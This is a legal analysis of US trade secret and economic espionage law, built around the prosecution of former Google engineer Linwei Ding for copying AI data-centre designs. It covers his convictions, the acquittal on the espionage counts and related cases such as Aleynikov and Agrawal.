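| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Stealing, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret; attempt; conspiracy | The same |
| **Mental state** | Acts knowingly, intends to convert the secret, and intends or knows that an owner will suffer injury | Acts knowingly, and intends or knows that a foreign state will benefit |
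| **Beneficiary** | Anyone except the owner; the benefit must be economic | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent; any benefit |
| **Commerce requirement** | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | None |
| **Maximum penalty for a person** | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both | 15 years in prison, a fine of $5 million, or both |
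| **Maximum fine for an organisation** | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions set the penalties. For an organisation, the secret's value includes the research and design costs it avoided by stealing the secret.

Under § 1837, both offences can cover conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if someone committed an act in the United States in furtherance of the offence. An engineer who downloads files in California and hands them over in another country meets the second condition.

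### Permission to open a file and permission to take it

Both the CFAA and the EEA use the phrase "without authorization," but the CFAA applies it to accessing a computer and the EEA applies it to taking, copying or sending a secret. A court therefore asks under the CFAA whether the person had permission to reach the file, and under the EEA whether they had permission to copy or remove it. Many employees are allowed to open files at work that they aren't allowed to take home.

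Suibin Zhang's case shows how both statutes can apply to one person. Through his job as a project engineer at Netgear, Zhang had access to a secure database belonging to Marvell, a semiconductor company. In March 2005 he accepted a job at Broadcom. Prosecutors accused him of taking Marvell's secrets, and three of the nine counts in his indictment were under the CFAA.

In *United States v. Zhang* (2010), the Northern District of California dismissed those three counts. Zhang had never worked for Marvell but was an approved outside user. Clark and Alexander (2010) report that the court accepted that his use of the documents was limited, but still found him "entitled to download the relevant documents because Marvell authorized his access". The trade secret charges went ahead, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction under § 1832 in November 2014, according to Gehring, in *Criminal Conviction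 Affirmed by Ninth Circuit for Trade Secret Theft*.

In *United States v. Donald Olgado* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that Olgado had obtained trade secrets without permission when he downloaded several thousand files containing them to an external drive. He worked for Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Company policy banned downloads to external drives, Olgado knew the policy applied to him, and he got around software meant to prevent such downloads.

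In *Olgado*, the court took its definition of "without authorization" from *Brekka*, its 2009 decision that an employee had not violated the CFAA by emailing his employer's documents to himself. The court read the phrase as "without permission" in both cases, but in *Olgado* it applied the phrase to obtaining the files rather than to using a computer, as it had in *Brekka*. *Olgado* is unpublished and does not bind later courts, though its reading follows the statute's wording closely.

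Permission under the EEA can also depend on the defendant's purpose, which *Van Buren* made irrelevant under the CFAA. Samarth Agrawal was a trader at the French bank Société Générale, which let him see the code for one of its high-speed trading systems. A colleague mistakenly gave him the code for another. The bank's computers prevented him from copying code to disks, so he pasted it into Word documents, printed more than a thousand pages and carried them home in a backpack. He later printed hundreds more. A hedge fund had offered him more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus a share of profits, to build similar systems.

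In *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a bank employee who testified that he had first taken code home to work on it for the bank and only later decided to use it for himself. The trial judge had told the jury that this was not a defence. Even if an employer approved of an employee taking a secret home to work on for the employer's benefit, the judge explained, the removal would become unauthorised once the employee began using the secret for someone else. The intent to convert could also arise at any time while Agrawal still had the code without authorisation. Agrawal did not challenge this reading of the EEA at trial, so the case supports it less strongly than a decision reached after full argument would.

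The Department of Justice charged Ding on a similar basis. His employment agreement forbade him to use confidential information "for any purpose other than for the benefit of Google". Breaking that rule would not violate the CFAA under *Van Buren*, and the indictment contains no CFAA count. But in an EEA prosecution, the rule is evidence that he had no permission to upload the files to a personal account.

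The EEA's other elements largely prevent the outcome that worried the Supreme Court, that breaking an office rule could become a federal crime. An employee who emails a confidential spreadsheet home to meet a deadline may break company policy, but does not intend to convert a trade secret or injure its owner.

### Copying or keeping a secret without using it

Neither offence requires the defendant to use the secret or show it to anyone. The statute covers copying and possessing a secret as well as sending or conveying it. If Asha copies the weights to a portable drive because she plans to sell them, she has committed theft of trade secrets even if the FBI arrests her before she leaves the company car park.

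The jury convicted Olgado on eleven counts of possession. The Ninth Circuit held that possession required knowledge of the files and either physical control or the power and intent to control them. Olgado met this test because he had downloaded the files himself and moved some to DVDs. He wanted the judge to tell the jury that possession also required access, but the appeals court rejected this as an extra element. An insider holding an encrypted weights file might therefore possess it before finding a way to open it.

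Possession is only part of the offence. Prosecutors also had to show what Olgado intended to do with the files, and they relied on circumstantial evidence. He had downloaded nearly everything needed to recreate one of his employer's products, estimated how much time a spinoff company would save, communicated outside normal work channels and lied when confronted. An engineer who forgets about an old work folder on a home computer would be much harder to convict.

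People who receive stolen secrets can also be guilty. A competitor who buys Asha's drive knowing she stole the weights commits one of the listed acts, and can face the same maximum sentence as she does if prosecutors prove the other elements.

### Attempt and conspiracy

Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed offences. A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, at least one of whom must do something to carry it out. If Asha agrees to copy weights for a competitor and the competitor sends her a portable drive, both may be guilty of conspiracy before she copies anything.

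To prove attempt or conspiracy, the government doesn't have to show that the information really was a trade secret, because guilt depends on the situation as the defendants understood it. According to the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, a defendant charged with attempt must have *reasonably believed* that the information was a trade secret. For conspiracy, the defendant and at least one other member must have agreed to convert information that they reasonably believed was a trade secret. If a company suspected Asha and put worthless numbers in the weights folder, she could still be guilty of attempt if she copied them believing they were the real model.

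The rule rests partly on the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Liew*, which concerned DuPont's technology for making titanium dioxide. A jury had convicted Walter Liew and his company of attempting and conspiring to commit both EEA offences, among other crimes. The appeals court reversed parts of the judgment but found no reversible error in the jury instruction it reviewed.

Attempt and conspiracy charges can help prosecutors when a defendant has a plausible argument that the material was already known. They don't fully settle the dispute, because the defendant's belief that the material was a trade secret must be reasonable. An engineer who read about a method in a published paper and then copied it from an internal document could argue that nobody would have thought it secret.

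### *United States v. Aleynikov* and the 2012 amendment

The EEA filled a gap in the law of stolen property. Courts had held that the National Stolen Property Act, which punishes moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" across state lines, did not cover purely intellectual property. Congress passed the EEA 25 years before the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren*, so prosecutors did not turn to it merely because of that ruling. After the EEA passed, they often charged computer offences and trade secret theft together, as they did with Zhang and Nosal.

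Prosecutors used all three statutes against Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who worked on the high-speed trading system of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Goldman paid him $400,000 a year. In 2009 he accepted a job for more than $1 million a year at Teza, a start-up that wanted to build a trading system within six months, though this normally takes a team several years.

On his last day at Goldman, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and the history of his commands. He downloaded the code at home, and the following month he took part of it to a meeting with Teza in Chicago. FBI agents arrested him when he flew back.

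The computer charge failed before trial. The government conceded that Aleynikov had permission to access the code but argued that he had broken the CFAA by violating Goldman's confidentiality rules. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2010), Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York rejected that argument, writing that how someone uses information is "utterly distinct" from whether the access was authorised. The Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in 2021.

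A jury convicted Aleynikov on the two remaining counts, and Cote sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012, one day after hearing argument, the Second Circuit reversed both convictions. It explained its decision that April in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012).

On the stolen property count, the court held that the statute required someone to take a physical thing. Aleynikov had uploaded intangible code, and later copying it to his own laptop and flash drive did not make it stolen goods. Goldman could also still use its code. An engineer who copied weights to a personal account would have a similar defence to a stolen property charge.

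The trade secret count depended on the commerce requirement. At the time, Section 1832 applied only to secrets related to or included in a "product that is produced for or placed in" commerce. The Second Circuit held that the trading system did not qualify, disagreeing with Cote, who had thought it did because Goldman built it to trade in interstate and foreign markets. The court read "placed in" commerce to mean products already on the market, and "produced for" commerce to mean products on their way there, such as prototypes. If "produced for" covered anything that helped a company do business, as Cote's reading implied, the words "placed in" would add nothing.

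The court also noted that § 1831 had no such limit, which suggested that Congress had put it in § 1832 deliberately. At oral argument, the government could not name a product that affected interstate commerce but fell outside its reading of § 1832. Goldman did not intend to sell or license its system, and its profits depended on nobody else having it, so the code fell outside § 1832.

This was a defensible reading of the words, but it had the strange result that a company could lose the statute's protection *because* a system was too valuable to sell. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the decision but found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt such conduct, and hoped Congress would return to the subject.

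Congress did so within months. Representative Smith of Texas said in the House debate that the case had revealed a "dangerous loophole" (Congressional Record). The *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, which became law on 28 December, widened the old phrase to cover secrets related to any product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce across state or national borders. The law firm Skadden explained in *Recent Amendment to the Economic Espionage Act* (2013) that § 1832 now protects wholly internal information if it relates to products or services used in commerce.

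Some prosecutions over internal software could succeed under the old wording. When the Second Circuit upheld Agrawal's conviction in 2013, it treated the securities that Société Générale traded as the relevant product and said that the trading code was related to them. Agrawal had not raised the issue at trial, so the court reviewed it only for plain error. If Congress had not changed the wording, prosecutors would have had to find a similar outside product in every case about internal software.

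The amendment matters for AI because companies do not sell much of their most valuable technology. A developer may sell answers from a model while keeping its weights, training software and chip designs to itself. Under *Aleynikov*, a model that a company was preparing to sell might have counted as "produced for" commerce, but there would have been serious doubt about whether software that only the company's own engineers used to run its data centres did. Now prosecutors can point to the service that the software supports. In the indictment against Ding, they used the amended wording and alleged that Google leased parts of its data centres to other companies, which trained their own models there.

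Prosecutors must still show some connection to commerce. Suppose a company has a model that only its researchers use and never intends to release it. Prosecutors could argue that the company uses the model to develop products for sale, or that the weights relate to another model that customers already use. Either argument would probably succeed if the company does ordinary commercial business, but would be harder to make for a laboratory that sells nothing and has no plans to start.

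### Immunity for confidential reports

An insider may need to disclose a trade secret to report a crime. Section 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, gives immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. It covers disclosures made in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed under seal, which the public cannot see, in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

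Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a memo suggesting that the company lied to a regulator about a safety test. She may give the memo to the regulator in confidence, even if it contains trade secrets. If the company fires her for this and she sues for retaliation, she may show the memo to her lawyer and use it in court, as long as she files it under seal and doesn't otherwise disclose it without a court order. Contractors and consultants have the same protection.

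The immunity does not cover giving the memo to a journalist or posting it online. It also does not clearly cover reporting conduct that is dangerous but lawful, because the engineer must suspect a violation of law. Nor does it excuse breaking into a restricted folder to get the evidence.

The immunity provision is less clear about copying. It protects "the disclosure of a trade secret", whereas the EEA also punishes copying and possession. An engineer who copied one memo for a regulator could argue that the immunity would be useless unless it covered the copying needed for the report. She would also have a strong defence that she never intended to convert the secret to anyone's economic benefit. Someone who copied an entire weights file to report a misleading memo would find the copying harder to explain.

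In any contract covering confidential information, employers must tell employees about the immunity or refer them to a policy document on how to report suspected violations. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover its lawyers' fees or extra damages for wilful theft if it later sues that employee under the federal trade secrets statute. The employee has the immunity whether or not the employer gave notice.

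### Protecting secrets in court

A trial could expose the information a company wants to protect. Prosecutors must show that the material was secret and valuable, and the defence must be able to argue that it was already known. A company might hesitate to report a theft if its chip designs would end up in a public court file.

Section 1835 requires the judge to make whatever orders are "necessary and appropriate" to keep trade secrets confidential. Before ordering disclosure of information that a company claims as a trade secret, the judge must let the company explain in a sealed filing why it wants the information kept confidential. If the judge then orders disclosure, the government can appeal immediately. A company does not waive trade secret protection by giving information to prosecutors or the court for the case, and disclosure in connection with the prosecution does not waive it unless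 the owner expressly consents.

These orders must also comply with the federal rules of procedure and evidence, so a judge cannot simply hide the disputed material from the defence. The public can see much less than the defence can. Ding's indictment, for example, divides the alleged secrets into seven categories and describes one only as design documents for the software that manages Google's TPUs.

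## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and what was he charged with?

Linwei Ding copied more than 1,200 documents from Google's network to a personal account while he was looking for work in China and then planning a company there. The documents at issue in his trial described the chips, software and networking equipment in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, then replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

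### The uploads and the job at Rongshu

Ding moved from China to California at 23. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reported on the trial, he earned a master's degree and worked at two chip-industry companies before joining Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres. He also took extensive notes on his work laptop, many of which contained text and screenshots from Google's intranet.

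In 2020 Ding began messaging a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies in 2021 and early 2022. None led to a job. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience in GPU research. Then the recruiter introduced him to Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer, and Ding spoke to its head by video in May 2022.

On 21 May he uploaded 129 files of notes to his personal account. Over about three months he uploaded nearly 600 files, including 55 that prosecutors later said were trade secrets. By mid-June Rongshu had offered him the post, with a monthly salary of 100,000 yuan (about $14,800), an annual bonus and stock. He accepted and kept his job at Google. The Department of Justice alleges that he never told Google about Rongshu.

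That August, Rongshu's head asked whether Ding could tell the company's engineers about Google's intranet, and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. He was partly right, since engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) still protects a trade secret that someone has memorised. The exchange suggests that Ding knew the documents were off limits, and by then he had uploaded hundreds of them.

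Ding spent late October 2022 to late March 2023 in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was there, and he and Rongshu's head began planning a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They asked investors for $5 million to $8 million to build a "Cluster Management System", which is also the name of Google's software for assigning work to its chips. They called the project Zhisuan, meaning "smart computing".

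Several prominent investment firms heard the pitch in April 2023 and declined, one because it wanted more technical detail. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for such detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He made the last upload in this series on 2 May 2023. The timing supports the prosecutors' account, but it is circumstantial. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them.

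### Zhisuan and the MiraclePlus pitch

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and took up the Zhisuan project himself. The superseding indictment says he had founded the company by 30 May, while The Wire China says he incorporated it in October. The uploads had stopped before either date. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), the trial judge nonetheless found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had made the uploads to benefit himself and the company he was forming.

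On 30 May Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that invests a standard $300,000 for a 7 percent stake. Prosecutors said he deceived the programme as well as Google. They alleged that his product video showed Google's technology, and that he listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference but gave an email address that Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus asked the supposed vice president for a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call happened, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

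That autumn he hired a small team and travelled around China looking for partners, some of them state-owned. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. On one slide he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of "cards" (boards that carry AI chips). Five days later he sent his team's chat group a document that mentioned their experience with Google's ten-thousand-card platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was strong evidence of what he wanted Google's designs for, because it was written for his own colleagues as well as for investors, to whom he may have exaggerated.

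### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues.

A Google investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and was not looking for another job. He then signed a "Self-Deletion Affidavit" stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. The investigator closed the case, unaware of the much larger set of files in the first account. An affidavit like this depends on the suspect's honesty, although a false one can later help prosecutors show that he was hiding something.

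Google also did not know that Ding was in China. He had asked an intern to scan his badge at the office, and she did on three days that week. She testified that employees often did this for each other after Google told them to return to the office, and that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up.

On 14 December, Ding booked a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December. Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

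Two days later, someone outside Google told the company about the MiraclePlus presentation. Google suspended Ding's network access, searched his activity logs and discovered the earlier uploads. The next morning Ding entered the office with a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and began deleting thousands of exported notes from his work laptop. About half an hour later Google locked the laptop remotely. Its security staff collected the laptop and his work phone on 4 January 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day.

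At about 6 a.m. on 6 January, the day before Ding's flight, 18 police officers and FBI agents arrived at his home with a search warrant. They broke down the door, handcuffed him at gunpoint, and seized his devices and passport. A week later the FBI searched his two online accounts and found the files.

During the house search, agents questioned Ding in a car without telling him he had the right to remain silent. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria excluded his answers from the trial, including his statement that he had taken the notes only for his career. Chhabria allowed the evidence from the devices because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily.

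### Seven categories of infrastructure secrets

The superseding indictment sorts the alleged trade secrets into seven categories, which cover the hardware and software for three kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **TPUs, the AI chips Google designs** | **Category 1:** specifications for the chip's four main components<br>**Category 2:** design, performance and operation of the chips, and of the machines and systems built from them | **Category 3:** design documents for software that manages each TPU, lets TPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
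| **GPUs, the AI chips Google buys** | **Category 4:** design, performance and operation of Google's custom GPU machines and systems | **Category 5:** design documents for software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| **SmartNIC, Google's custom network card** | **Category 6:** specifications for a component that moves large amounts of data with little delay | **Category 7:** design documents for the card's networking software |

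The alleged secrets in categories 4 and 5 concern what Google built around the GPUs, not the chips themselves.

None of the seven categories contains model weights, so the documents would not let someone run Gemini, Google's AI model, the way a copy of its weights would.

Prosecutors said their experts had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", but a defence expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system or parts of it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a design can save a competitor years of work without being enough to build the whole system. Under either view, the documents could have the economic value that the EEA requires.

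### How many documents he took

Official documents and news reports give very different totals because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Files with confidential information in Ding's first personal account | March 2024 indictment |
| More than 1,000 files | The same | February 2025 superseding indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said he transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Trial |
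| 105 documents | Documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | Trial |
| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | Trial |

The first figure comes from the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024). Neither indictment explains why the number doubled. The trial totals appear in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, and The Wire China gives the count of 2,425 pages. The Justice Department presumably relied on that count when it said after the verdict that Ding stole "more than two thousand pages". Some news coverage refers to 14,000 *files*, apparently confusing files with pages.

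The alleged trade secrets made up about 8 percent of the documents and 17 percent of the pages. The remaining documents could still be confidential under Google's rules, but prosecutors did not ask the jury to treat them as trade secrets. None of these totals include the 66 files from December 2023.

### Google's safeguards and why they missed the uploads

Both indictments describe Google's security at length to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Google had guards, and cameras at most entrances, and required employees to escort their guests. It also restricted access to files, used two-factor logins, logged file transfers, identified each device before letting it onto the network, and limited network access for employees travelling to countries such as China.

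Google also relied on rules and training. In his employment agreement, Ding promised to keep confidential information "in strict confidence", to retain none of it after leaving, and not to work on any business that directly related to Google's. He also signed a code of conduct that required him to protect trade secrets.

Despite all this, Google took more than nineteen months to discover the first upload, and the discovery began with an outside tip. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a security manager's testimony that Ding's copying method had evaded the company's internal systems. Other witnesses said that Google's software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day. Even the 129 files that Ding uploaded on 21 May 2022 were a tiny fraction of a day's activity.

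The volume explains why no person noticed the uploads, but software is supposed to pick out unusual activity from large amounts of data. Missing the badge trick is harder to excuse, because Google had a system for comparing where an employee's badge was scanned with where the employee's account was in use. In December 2023 Ding's badge was in California while he was working from China, yet Google did not flag the mismatch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called the company's work on insider threats "horrific".

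Ding's lawyers argued that Google protected the documents too weakly for them to count as trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied, and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Such broad access is hard to reconcile with the limits described in the indictments. The jury still convicted Ding on every theft count, so it must have found Google's measures reasonable for at least some documents in each category.

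### The two indictments

The grand jury returned the first indictment on 5 March 2024, and the FBI arrested Ding the next day in Newark, California. Its four counts, all under § 1832 of the EEA, concerned:

1. specifications for version 4 of the TPU
2. specifications for version 6 of the TPU
3. specifications for the GPU systems in Google's data centres
4. design specifications for the Cluster Management System software

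In the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, US Attorney Ismail Ramsey promised to prosecute the theft of trade secrets "by insiders like Ding". The first indictment described Ding's links to Chinese companies in detail but did not accuse him of acting for the Chinese government.

The superseding indictment of 4 February 2025 added that accusation. It replaced the four items with seven broader categories and charged each category twice, once as theft of trade secrets and once as economic espionage. Both sets of counts cover the same secrets and dates, so they differ mainly in what Ding allegedly intended or knew.

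To show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, prosecutors relied on three Zhisuan documents:

- a presentation, circulated on 17 November 2023, that cited Chinese government policies on AI
- an application in December to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which said his product would "help China" build world-class computing infrastructure
- an internal memo of 14 December about selling services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities

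All three date from at least seven months after 17 April 2023, the last date in the espionage counts. They show what Ding planned for his company at the end of 2023, but they don't necessarily show that he had the same plan when he copied the files. Chhabria later acquitted him of espionage because the evidence of his intent or knowledge was too weak, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

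### Why there was no hacking charge

Neither indictment charges Ding under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Paragraph 16 of the superseding indictment describes his broad authorised access, which covered the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

Ding's job included developing software for GPUs, but three of the seven categories concern TPUs. Had that paragraph been narrower, prosecutors might have argued that he opened files his job did not entitle him to see.

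Neither the indictments nor the Justice Department's announcements of them, including *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, explain why prosecutors did not charge Ding under the CFAA. The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is *Van Buren* and the department's own charging policy, since Ding, like the imaginary engineer Asha, was allowed to open what he copied. Prosecutors may also have seen little to gain from adding a CFAA charge, because the theft counts already carried longer maximum sentences.

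Ding came closest to a CFAA offence in his last days at Google. According to The Wire China, on 28 December he tried to open internal documents he had no permission to view, and the next morning he tried to log in after Google had suspended his access. Both attempts failed. The CFAA covers attempts, so a charge might have been possible, but it would not have covered the documents he had already copied.

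## Why were Ding's espionage convictions overturned while the theft convictions stood?

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew he would, when he took Google's documents. Ding dealt with Chinese state bodies months after he uploaded the documents, and the judge thought that even then he was trying to make money from the government. The theft convictions required proof that Ding meant someone other than Google to profit, whether or not a foreign state was involved, and the evidence of that intent was strong.

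### The refusal to dismiss the espionage counts

Ding's lawyers first challenged the espionage counts in early 2025, before trial. They argued that § 1831 covers only thefts that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated, and that no government had sponsored or coordinated this one. Prosecutors replied in March that the law is not limited to people acting on a foreign government's instructions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer must face indictment for AI trade secret theft* (2025).

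On 11 June 2025, Chhabria refused to dismiss the charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution* (2025) reports. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he would not read a requirement of sponsorship or coordination into § 1831, because the text of the offence mentions neither, although its title contains the word "espionage". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction had left some doubt on this point because it was recommended for cases of state-sponsored intelligence activity.

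Ding also argued that nobody could benefit from secrets he had never disclosed. Chhabria answered that the statute requires only intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. He added that the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical, because the word in § 1831 is "benefit" rather than the "economically benefit" used in § 1832.

The last dispute was whether the indictment described the necessary intent. Chhabria thought it did, because it cited an internal Zhisuan memo about marketing the company's services to public universities and municipal governments. He found much weaker support in the government's other theories, which relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his supposed wish to advance them. He called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state when he could have just been using an opportunity the state offered. He warned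 that prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, not just China as a country.

A court considering a motion to dismiss presumes that the indictment's allegations are true, as the Ninth Circuit explains in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025), so the ruling did not mean that prosecutors could prove their case.

### The trial

The trial opened in San Francisco on 12 January 2026 and lasted eleven days. Prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that Ding had wanted a bigger career than his skill could provide, "so he stole". According to Law360's case log, *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that Ding's cutting and pasting had removed information identifying Google as the author.

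Prosecutors also called an MIT computer science professor to show that the technology was valuable and not public, and a foreign policy expert to show that AI was a major priority for the Chinese government. The expert's testimony about the government's priorities was weak evidence of Ding's own aims. After the verdict, the Justice Department said the trial evidence also linked Ding to a talent programme and to two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

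The defence concentrated on whether the 105 documents were trade secrets at all. In Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), defence lawyer Lora Krsulich is quoted as telling jurors that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. She made several arguments about the documents:

- Google had already published much of the technology in patents, which anyone can read.
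- Google had put confidentiality labels on things that did not need them, including a cartoon.
- The information was worth little by itself, like one piece of a large puzzle, because the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on building the system.

The patent argument could defeat a claim to information that a patent disclosed, but not a claim to unpublished details in the same document, such as how Google made a patented design work at scale. The puzzle argument is weaker because the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) protects information with *potential* value to competitors, and a competitor with its own chips and engineers might need only a few missing pieces. A defence expert's testimony that the documents had minimal value to competitors addressed the legal test more directly.

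Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo also said of the documents in his closing argument, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government. Prosecutors had no evidence that anyone else had received them. This was not a complete defence, since copying a trade secret can be a crime even if the copier never uses it, but it made it harder to prove whom Ding intended to help than if he had given the documents to an official.

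The defence's portrayal of Google and the government as working together nearly backfired. Chhabria had excluded Ding's answers to FBI agents during the search of his home, but two days into the trial he warned the defence that this portrayal created a "grave danger" that he would let the jury hear those answers.

The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January and convicted Ding on all fourteen counts the next day, after about three hours. The verdict form required jurors to mark which documents they considered trade secrets. If they went through all 105 one by one, they spent an average of less than two minutes on each, though they had already heard more than two weeks of evidence about them.

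### Why the theft convictions stood

In February, Ding asked Judge Chhabria to overturn every conviction or order a new trial. In June, Chhabria rejected a separate claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 29 June he let the theft convictions stand but put off deciding whether the government had proved the intent required for espionage, as MLex reports.

A judge has more freedom to weigh the evidence when considering a new trial than when considering an acquittal, and may order a new trial in the interest of justice. Chhabria refused both requests on the theft counts, so he evidently thought those verdicts were more than barely defensible.

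Under the theft charges, the person who profits can be the thief himself. Ding was looking for a job in China when the uploads began, and he soon got one at Rongshu. Before the uploads ended, he was seeking investors for a supercomputer. Jurors therefore had evidence of a commercial motive from the months when he was copying.

Zhisuan did not exist when the uploads began, so it is hard to see how Ding could have meant to benefit that company at that point. This did not matter for the theft charges, because an intention to advance his own career or help Rongshu would have been enough. Prosecutors had no similar alternative for the espionage charges.

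### When Ding formed the intent

When a crime requires a particular intent, the defendant generally must have that intent while committing the criminal act. Suppose Asha, the imaginary engineer from earlier sections, copies her employer's weights in March to start her own company. In October a foreign state university offers to become a customer, and she agrees. She stole trade secrets in March, but the university's offer does not show that she had any foreign government in mind when she copied the weights.

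The uploads behind Ding's theft counts ended in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December of that year. To close this gap, prosecutors tried to show both that he had the intent earlier and that he committed the crime later.

Boome argued at a hearing on 12 May 2026 that a rational juror could conclude from Ding's conduct in November 2023 that he had planned it months before. Jurors may infer intent from later behaviour, and often have to, because few thieves write down their plans. But Chhabria called this inference "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News.

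At a second hearing in June, Boome went further and said that a jury could find Ding had conceived the plan "even as far back as May 2022". Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to find the intent proved beyond a reasonable doubt even as of spring 2023. The May 2022 date looks even harder to defend, because Ding was then a job applicant whom several companies had turned down, and ChatGPT, which prompted his supercomputer project, would not be released for another six months.

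The judge's final order described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360. Adams and Brown (2026), two defence-side commentators, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. If Ding was improvising, his plans in late 2023 are weak evidence of what he was thinking a year earlier.

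The government's other argument relied on Ding's download of the documents from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023. By then he had been courting state customers for months, so if the download was part of the crime, his intent and his criminal conduct would overlap in time.

Prosecutors described the downloads in different ways. In May, Roland Chang called the uploads and downloads "two separate instances of the same crime". In June, Molly Priedeman called them "different means of committing the same crime" and stressed that the secrets, scheme and goal had stayed the same.

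Chhabria doubted that the downloads were theft, because Ding already had the documents. Each upload could be a new theft, since it took different information from Google, but moving the same files to another device took nothing more. He also told prosecutors that they had not presented the downloads to the jury as theft of trade secrets.

Prosecutors have a reasonable argument against the first objection, based on the words of the statute. Both EEA offences list "downloads" and "copies" among the prohibited acts, alongside stealing, and the statute contains no exception for copying a secret one has already stolen. Google had not authorised Ding to put the files on his own computer. Chhabria's reading does, however, avoid the odd result that a thief commits a new federal crime each time he copies files he has already stolen.

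The second objection is much harder to answer. The Supreme Court held in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that a court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that nobody presented to the jury. Otherwise a defendant could go to prison for conduct he had no chance to contest at trial. Fondo told Chhabria that prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" to the jury. The dates in the espionage counts also ended in April 2023.

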